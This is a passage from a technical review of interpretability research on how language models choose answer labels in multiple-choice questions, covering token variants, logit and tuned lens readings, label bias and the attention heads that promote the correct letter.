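The formulas assume one token per option, but a model could answer the corn question with "A", " A" (a space and the letter), "(A", "a" or "yellow". In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, for instance, "D" and " D" are separate tokens (entries 35 and 423).

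*Mind the Gap* measured how the final output of 15 models changes when the space before the answer label moves from the end of the prompt into the label's token. On MMLU, every model was more accurate with spaced letters than with bare ones, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9% and Qwen 3 8B from 72.8% to 74.6%. The change also put Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the most accurate model, with Qwen rising from 81.9% to 83.2% and Llama from 82.3% to 82.6%. On another benchmark, the accuracy difference between the two formats reached 11.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. With number labels, moving the space made no difference for Llama 3.1 8B, because its vocabulary keeps the space and the digit as separate tokens.

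The two conditions differ in both the prompt and the scored token, so these gains do not measure the effect of reading the wrong variant at a fixed position. That effect is sometimes very small. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, three Qwen3 models answered questions about 240 reading passages, and scoring the letters with or without the space gave the same option in 96% to 98% of cases.

In other cases, using the wrong variant of a token makes the measurement unreliable. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examined a benchmark of 9,000 yes/no questions about images. The original scoring rule compared the logits of one "yes" token and one "no" token, neither of which the model ever produced as its first token. Under this rule, 76% of answers to the adversarial questions were recorded as "yes", and 63% of those were right. Using the highest logit among several variants of each word instead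 lowered the share of "yes" answers to 45%, of which 87% were right.

Researchers can combine the set $V_o$ of variants for an option in two ways:

$$s_\ell(o) = \max_{v \in V_o} s_\ell(v) \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_\ell(o) = \log \sum_{v \in V_o} e^{s_\ell(v)}$$

Scoring an option by the maximum over its token variants can give a different result from summing their probabilities. Suppose "A" and " A" have logits of 3.0 and 2.9, while "B" and " B" have 3.2 and 0. The maximum favours B, which the model would also write if it always chose its top token. The sum favours A, which has 60% of the two options' combined probability. The sum is a better match for the option mass, because the option mass is also a sum of probabilities.

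Counting more variants of each label does not always improve the measurement. The label A can be confused with the English article, and this problem is probably worse for "a", which is nearly always the article. B, C and D have no such double meaning. A lens study that counted "a" toward option A could therefore find a false preference for A at layers where ordinary words score highly.

Answer texts raise a different problem, because they may begin with the same token. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) asked models for their stance on various topics, and "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" both start with the token "Strongly" in the Qwen and Llama vocabularies. The researchers multiplied the probability of "Strongly" by the probability of the next word. A lens reading at the answer position covers only the first token, so it can't separate the two options this way.

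Option mass can also be high but meaningless when the options share a first token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* gives an example from G-Eval, a method in which a language model rates texts. Adding a space before each of the five possible ratings raised their mass in Qwen3 4B from 0.00001 to 0.99. But all five then began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical.

### Whether the top label matches the written answer

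Even with the right tokens, the top label may not be the answer the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in six instruction-tuned models. They let each model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the chosen option. Although the models were told to reply to MMLU questions with only a single letter, Llama 2 7B's reply disagreed with its top label on 51.4% of questions. The rate was 13.2% for Llama 2 70B and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its top labels.

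Refusals caused some of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but its label scores still yielded a letter each time. The prompt could also distort the scores. On opinion questions, a format example that ended in "Answer: C" led the label scores of Llama 2 70B to favour C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that some models put the answer letter after the first token of the reply. Llama 2 began its replies with a space token, and Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:". Gemma's written answers disagreed with its top first-token label on 56.8% of MMLU questions, and its accuracy was 50.8% when scored by written answer and 30.2% when scored by first-token label. Scoring the position where the letter normally appeared made the label choices slightly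 more stable under changes to the prompt, but still less stable than the written answers. The end of the prompt may therefore be the wrong place for a logit lens study to look for the choice of a letter.

These models are now several generations old. *Scoring the Wrong Question* tested the newer Qwen3 models on the reading questions without a reasoning stage. Their top label matched the written answer every time an answer could be extracted. If a model always writes its top token, this match is expected whenever that token is a label and serves as the answer, unless the model changes its answer later in the reply. So it helps to know how often the top token is a label.

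### Reading the labels alone or the whole vocabulary

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* reports label-only and full-vocabulary accuracy for several instruction-tuned models on MMLU. Label-only accuracy is how often the correct label beats the other labels, while full-vocabulary accuracy requires it to beat every other token. The researchers measured both accuracies with and without a prefix that started the model's reply with words like "my answer is:".

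| Model | Prefix | Label-only accuracy | Full-vocabulary accuracy | Top token is a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 63.1% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 68.4% | 64.0% | 99.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | No | 68.9% | 61.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B | Yes | 69.1% | 66.1% | 97.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | No | 76.4% | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | Yes | 79.7% | 37.0% | 41.2% |

Without the prefix, Llama and Phi-4 ranked the labels well but rarely began their answers with one. The prefix changed Llama's full-vocabulary accuracy by nearly 58 points and its label-only accuracy by about 5, so most of the first change must come from format rather than knowledge. In the row where Llama's top token was a label 99.3% of the time, the two accuracies should differ by at most 0.7 points, but they differ by 4.4. They were probably computed with different variants of the labels or in different set-ups.

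Full-vocabulary accuracy mixes the two abilities. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses it as the main measure and reports that adding the chat template raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 84.5% to 91.0% on English multiple-choice questions, and from 33.5% to 80.5% on a version with symbols. These figures do not show whether the template helped the model choose the right option or only start with the right kind of token.

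Label-only scores have the opposite weakness, since they always produce a winner, even among tokens that the model has almost no chance of writing. *Scoring the Wrong Question* tested whether such a winner is meaningful. One test used lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates a model's confidence by asking it whether a proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False" and reading the probability of "True". On 500 trivia questions, the most likely start of the response for three Qwen3 models was almost always "(A" or "(B". "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.00000005.

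The researchers then checked how often a correct answer received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. Using the raw probability of "True" as the score gave 47%, while comparing "True" with "False" alone gave 86%. The order of two tokens can therefore be informative even when both are very improbable. But in the paper's main experiment, where the models predicted whether a reader would answer correctly, the same kind of comparison among five improbable numbers stayed at chance (49%). A low option mass at a middle layer therefore doesn't prove that the label order is noise, but it is a reason to check that order against something else.

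The choice between the two readings matters most at those layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) applied the logit lens to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B as they judged whether a news article was real or fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token in the whole vocabulary was often an ordinary word. Full-vocabulary accuracy stayed near zero until about layer 22 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and until a similar relative depth in Qwen. Accuracy would be unlikely to be that low if the reading compared only A and B, because guessing gives about 50%.

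Singh and colleagues also compared two definitions of confidence: the probability of the top token, and the leading label's share of the combined probability of A and B. On one dataset's unaltered articles, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 0.016 under the first definition and 0.021 under the second. The largest effects in the study differed by at most about 0.05 between the two definitions. But this comparison covers only the final layer, where the models already predict a letter. At layer 18 of the worked example, the prediction would count as a high-confidence error under the first definition, because "The" has 68% of the probability, but as a low-confidence correct answer under the second, because B has 35% of the probability assigned to the options.

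## How the option labels rise above the other tokens

Singh and colleagues found that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word, so the option labels have to rise above much of the vocabulary in rank before a model can output one. Gupta and colleagues traced this rise in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They decoded every layer with the tuned lens, using maps its developers published.

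### Common tokens lead in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues first gave each model the start of an English Wikipedia passage, cut off at a random word, and had it predict the next token. They grouped the tokens by how often each occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent, including "the", make up about a quarter of the text. The next 90 make up 16% to 20%, the next 900 a similar share, and the remaining tens of thousands 35% to 40%.

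At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens for more than 75% of the passages. In the final output, that share fell to about a third. Tokens outside the most frequent thousand ranked first for about 10% of the passages in the early layers, and this share roughly quadrupled by the last layer.

By the final layer, Pythia had replaced most of its first-layer readings, including almost 80% of those from the ten most frequent tokens and nearly all of those from outside the most frequent hundred. The 20% that remained from the top ten suggest that the first-layer readings already depend a little on the text. "The" makes up only 4% to 5% of the text, so a lens that always returned "the" would probably be wrong well over 80% of the time.

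Gupta and colleagues call the early readings guesses. After one or two layers, attention has gathered little of the context, so a common word is the safest prediction. But a tuned lens also falls back on common tokens when a state gives it little information.

The paper's appendix has several tests of this objection. When the researchers used the logit lens, which has no training, most of the top tokens at the early layers were rare. They attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers, since a roughly random pick from the vocabulary would usually be a rare token. That is plausible, but it means that the early lead of common tokens appears only in the trained readout. They also argue that a biased lens would favour common tokens at every layer, because all the maps share one training objective. This doesn't follow if the lens favours common tokens only when a state carries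 little information, since later states carry more.

In the retraining test described earlier, "the" remained the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This is a strange result if Gupta and colleagues scaled down the token's own term in the divergence by the full factor of 1,000. If $w_v$ is the weight on token $v$, the lens that minimises the weighted loss satisfies

$$q^*(v) \propto w_v\, p_L(v)$$

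so "the" would have a thousandth of its usual odds and could hardly ever come first. The training may have stopped well short of this optimum. Or the change may have affected only the places in the text where "the" was the expected word, while the lens went on learning from the probability of "the" everywhere else. In that case, "the" could still have become its default.

The objection is weaker for option labels. B, C and D are uncommon in general text, so a lens is unlikely to return them by default. If they reach the top ranks together, the state probably contains information about the question's format. A is a partial exception because it is also an article.

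### Labels gather in the first half of the network

Gupta and colleagues then gave the models four tasks with fixed sets of answers: MMLU, judging whether a film review is positive or negative (SST), judging whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. In SST, the labels are the words "positive" and "negative". Each prompt started with four worked examples. The researchers plotted the average vocabulary rank of each label at every layer.

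All four models showed a similar pattern. The labels rose from low in the vocabulary ranking to the top few places, usually within the first half of the layers, and then competed with each other in the remaining layers. The researchers call these two phases "option-collection" and "option-reasoning". On MMLU, Pythia's leading label kept changing after all four letters had reached the top places.

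These figures are average ranks, so a few questions can distort them. The four letters could also be the highest-ranked tokens at a layer where their combined probability is still small.

The worked examples probably affect the timing as well. By the time the model reaches the real question, the prompt has already shown four answers in the right format, so the model can predict another letter regardless of the question's content. Other prompts make a letter much less predictable. In the prefilling experiments described earlier, labels rarely reached first place in Llama 3.1 8B, even at the final layer, when the reply was not prefilled. The labels also seemed to rise later in Singh and colleagues' readings of Llama 3 8B. Part of this delay may come from their stricter measure, which required the correct label to rank first, and part from their use of the logit lens.

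The ranks don't establish that the later layers deliberate, although the name "option-reasoning" implies it. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters as they wrote free text. In most of them, the tokens settled only late in the network. The top-ranked token therefore often changes in late layers even when the model has no options to compare.

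### Moving a sentiment question into an MMLU run

To test the two phases without a lens, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching. One layer at a time, they replaced the vector at the answer position of an MMLU prompt with the one from a sentiment prompt, and recorded whether the model output one of the letters A to D, one of the words "positive" and "negative", or something else.

Pythia 6.9B still answered the MMLU question with a letter after a patch in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in the late layers. The other models behaved similarly.

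An early patch fails because it changes only one position. The MMLU question and its worked examples remain at the earlier positions, and attention heads in the remaining layers can use them to restore the letter format. After a late patch, the remaining layers no longer restore it. The test therefore identifies the layer by which the state at the answer position has fixed the set of labels. In three of the models, patches began to succeed at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed only option labels among the top-ranked tokens.

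Llama 3 8B was the exception. In one of its sentiment examples, the top two tokens were still "positive" and "neutral" at layer 28, although "neutral" was not an option. On MMLU, three of the four option letters reached the top four places, but a lower-case letter sometimes took the remaining place. Llama 3 apparently promotes tokens that suit the type of question, even if they don't exactly match the options in the prompt. The patched vector may work similarly. The two prompts differ in topic and format as well as in their labels, so the vector could encode that the question is about sentiment, and later layers could supply the two labels.

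The test doesn't show that the later layers compare the options. The patched run would output a sentiment label whether Pythia had already selected "negative" by the layer of the patch or had only narrowed the answer to the two sentiment labels, and the researchers' count would be the same in both cases.

Comparing each patched output from the same runs with the answer to the original review could separate these cases. After the patch, the model has no access to the film review, because the MMLU text occupies all the earlier positions. If the output usually matched the original answer, the saved vector must already have contained the choice or the information that determines it. If the output were "positive" for nearly every review, the vector would have carried the set of labels without the choice. The choice could also start elsewhere in the prompt, since Wong and colleagues could decode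 the position of the winning option immediately after the last option.

### A preference for one label

Once the option labels have risen above the other tokens, one of them may lead for reasons unrelated to the question. Gupta and colleagues found a bias towards A in the middle layers of Pythia on MMLU. On the sentiment task, "positive" was ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. The other models had similar biases, which were extreme in GPT-2 XL.

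The sentiment result is consistent with Pythia making some of its choices before the last layer. Suppose half the reviews are negative, and a middle layer already ranks the right word first on all the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones. That layer would get 80% of the reviews right, but "positive" would still rank first on 70% of them, with an average rank of 1.3 against 1.7 for "negative".

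A similar preference reaches GPT-2's final output. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, tested the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, without worked examples. They kept only questions whose correct answer was not A, so each A in the results below is an error. The correct answers in the first and third tests are a name and a year, respectively, which GPT-2 usually gets right when it only has to complete a sentence.

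| Test (number of options) | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (2) | 45.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Logical deduction (3) | 63.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Years (4) | 32.1% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science (4) | 54.6% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 69.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 34.8% | 81.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

The preference for A is strong but varies by task. GPT-2 XL chose A on 98% of the year questions but only 17% of the logic questions. The models still favoured A, especially the two largest, when Li and Gao replaced the questions with random characters or random words. One or two worked examples helped, but average accuracy stayed below 50% for all four model sizes.

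An example from the paper's 2025 version suggests that part of this preference has little to do with options. The question asks which of three books on a shelf is leftmost, and the correct answer is B. GPT-2 Small gave A 17.1% of the probability, followed by "The" with 8.8%, "On" with 3.5% and "I" with 3.0%. B ranked about twentieth, with 0.9%. When the researchers reordered the options so that C was correct, the same four tokens kept the top four places, and C had 0.4%. All four tokens often start a sentence, so GPT-2 Small may have been predicting the start of a sentence, in which case the labels as a group had not risen at all.

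### Where the preference for A comes from

Li and Gao looked for the source of the preference by breaking each MLP's output into parts. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$m = \sum_n k_n v_n$$

where the value vectors $v_n$ are part of the model's weights and the coefficients $k_n$ depend on the prompt. The researchers projected these parts through the unembedding and compared the logit of A with that of the correct label. The strongest pushes towards A came from late MLPs, such as layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and layer 34 of 36 in GPT-2 Large (counting from 0). The last one or two layers favoured the correct label, but not by enough to make up for the earlier ones.

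These comparisons between layers are rough because Li and Gao normalised each component's output by its own length, which can make a small contribution look as large as a big one, as the earlier two-token example showed. The normalisation may also be why they place the preference later than Gupta and colleagues did. But the two studies used different models and prompts, and a preference that appears in the middle layers can keep growing in later ones.

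The value vectors are easier to interpret. The main one in GPT-2 Small decodes to "The", "This", "A", "There", "It", "In", "We", "If", "When" and "An". Li and Gao see this as a preference for A that the model stored during training, but a simpler reading is that the vector promotes words that start sentences. In GPT-2 Medium, the top tokens are mostly articles and similar words ("a", "an", "another", "some"). Only some vectors in the two larger models point more clearly to the letter, with tokens like "A", "AAF" and "AAAA". So at least in the smaller models, A seems to benefit from the same common-word predictions that the labels have to overtake.

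Editing the vectors confirmed that they matter. Li and Gao subtracted the unembedding row for A from a value vector and added eight times the row for the correct label:

$$v \leftarrow v - W_U[\mathrm{A}] + 8\, W_U[\mathrm{correct}]$$

After one such edit, GPT-2 Small scored 100% on ARC-Challenge, which can't reflect its knowledge of science. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has about 65 times as many parameters, scored 52.3% on the same benchmark in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2024). According to the 2025 version, the evaluation did not use the correct answers, but a score this high suggests that the edit somehow supplied the correct letter. The result shows that a single value vector can determine which letter GPT-2 outputs, but not that GPT-2 would answer well without the preference for A.

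Some late attention heads also placed more weight on the A in the prompt than on the correct label. Swapping the two weights in one head of GPT-2 Medium raised accuracy on the name questions above 90%. The same change gave an accuracy of only 22% to 24% on ARC-Challenge, and similar changes in GPT-2 XL had very little effect. Li and Gao conclude that the MLPs matter more than the attention heads.

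### Label bias in newer models

Newer models differ in which label they prefer. Choi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct favoured D and Bloomz 7B favoured A, and that both preferences were stronger on questions the models got wrong. Models may rely more on the label when they have a weak grasp of the content, although a model that favours D will also make more of its errors by choosing D.

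A model can be sensitive to the order of the options for reasons other than a preference for one letter. In *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested Llama 2 7B on MMLU with the options in different orders. Its accuracy fell by 22.1 points when they required a correct answer in every order, and rose by 8.1 points when one correct order was enough. The order therefore determined whether the model was right on about 30% of the questions. But even when one correct order was enough, its accuracy stayed below 50%. A model that always chose the same letter would be right in some order on every question, so a fixed letter preference can't explain most of Llama 2's errors.

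The layer at which the bias arises in these models is harder to identify. For each question, Choi and colleagues shuffled the options, averaged the model's internal vectors over the orders it got wrong, and subtracted the average over the orders it got right. They then averaged these differences over 32 questions. The resulting vector was longest in the final layers, so they conclude that the bias is strongest there. But vectors in the residual stream generally get longer with depth. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, corrected for this growth when testing a claim that attention heads responsible for social bias sit in late layers. With the correction, neither Qwen 2.5 7B nor Llama 3.1 8B showed the late concentration. Social bias differs from a preference for D, but vector length is an equally poor guide to where either one starts. The subtraction is also a problem because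 wrong and right orders often lead to different letters, and states that are about to produce different letters have to differ near the output, wherever the preference began.

Choi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias at the unembedding by zeroing the weights for the entries of the final vector that interacted most with their bias vector. With 32 entries removed, Llama 3's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 52.3% to 56.7%, while Mistral 7B's barely changed (67.4% to 67.2%). An edit at the unembedding affects contributions from every layer, so Llama 3's gain does not show that the bias originated there.

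Interventions inside the network suggest that the source of the bias differs between models. *UniBias* (2024) reports that removing biased MLP vectors and attention heads improved performance across 12 language datasets when the prompts included worked examples. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers rather than write them. The researchers removed the directions that encoded the position of the selected answer, then measured how much accuracy still varied with the position of the correct one. On MMLU, the standard deviation across positions fell from 15.0 to 7.7 points in a DeBERTa model and from 5.3 to 4.2 in one based on Llama 8B. In another Llama-based model, removing the directions made almost no difference on any of the four benchmarks, and on one of them the standard deviation stayed at 5.9 points. Either that model's remaining bias does not lie along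 those directions, or later computation restores it.

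## How attention heads promote one label over the others

A model that ranks A, B, C and D above every other token still has to rank the correct one first. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the components that do this in models that answer well. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,000 from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and 105 colour questions like the one about corn.

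The researchers first checked which models could handle the format. Each question came in 12 versions, which put the correct answer on each of the four lines and used three sets of labels (A to D, 1 to 4, and Q, Z, R and X). A model that always picks the same label would score 25%. Many models got all or nearly all of the colour questions right but did far worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. The colour questions test the format but require no knowledge, so the researchers attribute these models' errors on the other two sets to the difficulty of the questions. This is reasonable, but the format may also be easier to handle in the colour questions. A model can find "yellow" on line A by matching it to the same word in the question, and MMLU rarely offers such a match. A model that favours two answers about equally might also link them to their labels less reliably.

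The researchers kept the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the best performers in their respective model families. All three scored more than 20 points above chance on every set. Most of the results come from prompts with three worked examples and the labels A to D.

### Patching points to layer 24

The researchers ran the patching test described earlier, copying the vector at the colon from a prompt with yellow on line B into one with yellow on line A. In Olmo, copying it from any layer before 24 left the prediction at A, apart from a small effect at layers 22 and 23 on HellaSwag. Copying it from layer 24 changed the prediction to B, and the later layers did not change it back. Results were much the same for other pairs of letters.

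They then patched the attention and MLP outputs separately. Most of the effect came from attention at layer 24, where just one of the 32 heads was responsible. For this last test they used a subset of HellaSwag and only the last ten layers, because attention in earlier layers had shown no effect.

Because yellow is the right answer in both prompts, the test can only locate the point at which information about the line or the label reaches the answer position. The model may have chosen yellow well before that, and the experiments by Wong and colleagues suggest that models choose the content first. As with the sentiment patches, an earlier patch may fail only because the head in layer 24 can still retrieve A from the unchanged option lines.

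### Why the label shows up later

Under the logit lens, the predicted label gains most at layers 26 and 29, in both logits and probability, on all three sets of questions. Layer 24, which determines the label, does not stand out in the same way. It comes two to five layers before the layers that promote the label.

The sum of layer outputs shows how this can happen. Let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes to the stream at layer 24, and $\delta_k$ the change that this causes in the output of a later layer $k$. If the divisor $\sigma$ stays about the same, the final logit of B minus that of A changes by

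$$(w_B - w_A) \cdot \frac{g \odot \big(\delta + \sum_{k>24} \delta_k\big)}{\sigma}$$

The lens at layer 24 measures only the first term in the brackets. If the head in layer 24 writes something like "the answer is on line B" in a direction that hardly affects the letters' scores, that term is close to zero. Heads in layers 26 to 29 can still use the information to raise B's score, and their contributions make up the rest of the sum. Patching measures the whole sum, so it identifies layer 24 as important.

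Wiegreffe and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a couple of layers to turn encoded information into higher scores for a token. Their experiments are consistent with this hypothesis but do not trace the path from the head in layer 24 to the later heads.

Llama and Qwen produced similar results, although the important layers and the size of the logits differed. Qwen promoted A most strongly at layer 20 and promoted the four letters more evenly from layer 22. When the labels were random letters such as Q, Z, R and X, the decisive layer in Olmo shifted from 24 to 29.

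### Attention separates the labels

To see what drives the gains, the researchers ran HellaSwag questions and projected each layer's attention and MLP outputs separately through the unembedding. At layer 29, both greatly raised the labels' logits. The MLPs raised all four by about the same amount, so their contribution to the logit difference was close to zero. The logit difference grew because of attention at layers 26, 27 and 29. Layer 31 then raised the logits of all tokens, which has no effect on the probabilities.

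In Olmo, once one attention head has brought "line B" to the colon, other heads apparently account for most of the rise in B's logit relative to the other labels. An MLP could also use that information at the colon to raise only B's logit, but the MLPs seem to do less of this than the heads.

Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer gave any label a noticeable score. Mostly the same heads raised the labels and separated them from each other, and some did so only for particular letters. The Qwen model showed a similar pattern. Both results count only the heads' direct contributions.

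### Prompts without worked examples

Adding three worked examples to the prompt makes Olmo give nearly all its probability to one label but barely changes its accuracy. The change in probability arises in the last layers. With the examples, layers 29 to 31 promote all the labels, especially the predicted one.

In the same comparison, the scores of the valid labels fell temporarily at layer 28, between the two layers with the largest gains.

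The examples seem mainly to affect how strongly the model favors answering with a letter at all, much as prefilling the reply did for Llama 3.1 8B.

### When the ability appears in training

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested copies of the base Olmo 7B saved at different points in training. Accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps. The model therefore learned the format within the first sixth of its roughly 652,000 training steps, when it still did poorly on the harder questions.

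At 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, the model ranked the correct label first, but only narrowly. With further training, its logit lead over the other labels widened until it alone had a high probability. The scoring rule counts an answer as correct however small this lead is. If the other three labels are tied, a lead of 0.5 logits gives the correct label about 35% of the four labels' combined probability, and a lead of 5 logits gives it about 98%.

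Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that narrow margins may also explain why Li and Gao could change GPT-2's answers by editing a single value vector. Even the fully trained Olmo had small margins on harder questions that it got right. On those questions, the correct label's scores varied more from question to question, and layers 30 and 31 raised them less than on the colour questions.

### Only correct answers

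The main limitation of these patching and projection results is that they come from questions the models answered correctly, so they do not show how a model arrives at a wrong letter. The same heads might promote the wrong label, or they might fail to separate the labels, so that a bias toward one letter decides the answer.

The correct answers also include some lucky guesses. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among four options, and scores 60%. Then it knows about 47% of the answers and guesses another 13% correctly, so more than a fifth of its correct answers are guesses. Lucky guesses affect patching less because the model has to answer both versions of the prompt correctly. If the guesses are independent, only about 7% of the pairs it answers correctly are lucky guesses. The projection graphs average over all the correct answers, including the lucky guesses.

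### Correct letter heads in Chinchilla

Wiegreffe and colleagues show which layers and heads matter in Olmo, but say less about what those heads attend to. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues had studied this earlier in Chinchilla, a closed model from Google DeepMind, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). The version they analysed has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each, or 5,120 in all.

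Lieberum and colleagues chose the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla partly because smaller versions could not do the task. On MMLU with five worked examples, the models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters scored 25%, 26% and 68% by letter. They scored 27%, 32% and 65% by answer text, so the 7-billion model had a little knowledge that it could not express as a letter. In a copying task much like the colour questions, the two smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D. They could raise the labels above other tokens, the first of the two steps, but could not favour the right one. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because their training data contained too few multiple-choice questions, not because of their size. The later success of Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B supports this explanation.

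To find the components that separate the labels, they took each component's direct contribution to the logit of a label $o$, written $\Delta_c(o)$, and subtracted the average over the four labels:

$$\Delta_c^{\text{net}}(o) = \Delta_c(o) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o' \in O} \Delta_c(o')$$

A component that adds 3 to every label's logit gets a net score of zero. One that adds 3 to B and 1 to each of the others gets 1.5 for B. The researchers gave Chinchilla questions, without worked examples, from six MMLU subjects on which it did well. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive net contributions. When they copied the outputs of all 45 components from one prompt into another with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to the first prompt's letter.

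Most of the 13 MLPs strongly promoted one or two letters when those letters were correct, whereas Olmo's MLPs raised all four labels together. The subtraction explains some of this difference because it removes whatever a component adds equally to all labels, but components may also have different roles in the two models.

The heads fell into four rough groups.

| Type of head | What it attends to from the answer position |
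|---|---|
| Correct letter | The label of the correct option |
| Uniform | All four labels about equally |
| Single letter | Mostly one fixed label |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The head with the largest direct contribution was a correct letter head in layer 40. On the corn question, such a head would attend from the end of the prompt to the "A" in front of "yellow" and copy that letter into the output scores.

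But the vector at "A" cannot contain the word "yellow", which comes after it, so the head must identify the right label some other way. Lieberum and colleagues found that the information arrives through the head's query. Other heads, which they call content gatherers, attend from the answer position to the last tokens of the correct answer's text and copy information from them. The most important one is in layer 24, less than a third of the way up this model. It adds very little to the letters' scores directly, yet patching it had one of the largest effects on the answer. When the researchers fed its patched output only into the correct letter heads, those heads shifted their attention towards the corresponding label. The Olmo experiments suggest this kind of link between an early cause and a later, visible gain, but do not trace it.

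### What the correct letter heads match

A head's attention depends on the product of a query and a key. Lieberum and colleagues split each into its average over many prompts (marked with a bar) and the remainder (marked with a tilde):

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \tilde q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \tilde k + \tilde q \cdot \tilde k$$

The first two terms are the same for every label, so they cannot favour any label over the others. The third would favour the correct label if that label carried a feature marking it as correct and the head attended to that feature on every question. In practice, only the fourth term contained significant information about the answer. The key seems to encode which item in the list a label belongs to, and the query encodes which item the head should attend to.

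Reducing the queries and keys to three dimensions did not noticeably weaken the attention heads. In these dimensions, the keys of the four labels formed separate clusters, like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct answer pointed roughly towards the matching cluster.

If the code meant "first item", "second item" and so on, it should work with any labels. The researchers tested this by changing the prompt. Removing the introductory sentence, or replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons, made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance at stake. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without any intervention, and the correct letter heads did not seem to help. In an informal check, these heads placed almost no attention on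 the numbers.

The code therefore reflects both a label's place in the list and the particular letters A to D. A forum post presenting the work under the same title, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, calls the list-position feature "pretty messy". Some patching results were also odd. When the researchers patched the 45 components one at a time on prompts where B was correct, nearly all of them lowered B's score. Lieberum and colleagues could not firmly explain this but suspected that other components were compensating.

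### Heads that copy an option

Newer open models have heads that resemble the content gatherers. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found them in Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They gave each model a factual question, added a passage that argued for a wrong answer, and kept the cases in which the model then chose that answer. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output from a run without the passage.

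In Llama 3 8B, one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. It attends from the answer position mainly to the line break at the end of an option and copies that option's identity. Restoring its full output raised the correct label's probability by 47.3 percentage points on average. Restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42.1 points, so most of the damage came from attending to the wrong option.

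This covers some of what studies of correct answers leave out. When a passage misleads the model, the same head still selects the option, but the wrong one. A model that doesn't know the answer may go wrong in another way.

The head also affects answers outside persuasion. Sun and colleagues used 500 pairs of prompts, where a short context left the answer open in the first prompt and settled it in the second. Copying the head's output from the second prompt into the first changed the answer to the supported one in 44.6% of cases, and no other head in the model had as large an effect on the supported answer's probability. The leading head in Qwen3 4B changed the answer in only 6.0% of cases, although it narrowed the gap considerably.

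### The dispute over a "correct answer feature"

These studies don't establish how a head finds the right option. One proposal is that the model rates each option while processing it and stores the rating in a "correct answer feature" at the end of the option. A head at the answer position then only has to attend to the option with the highest rating. Another proposal is that the model stores a summary of each option's content at the end of the option, and the head matches these summaries against the question. Lieberum and colleagues suggested this second mechanism for the content gatherers, but called it speculation.

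The forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that the first proposal cannot be a complete explanation. The model processes text from left to right, so a rating at the end of an option can depend only on the text up to that point. Suppose a prompt asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors. The model cannot rate the first option at the end of that option, because the second hand has not yet appeared. The same problem arises for every option if the question comes after the list.

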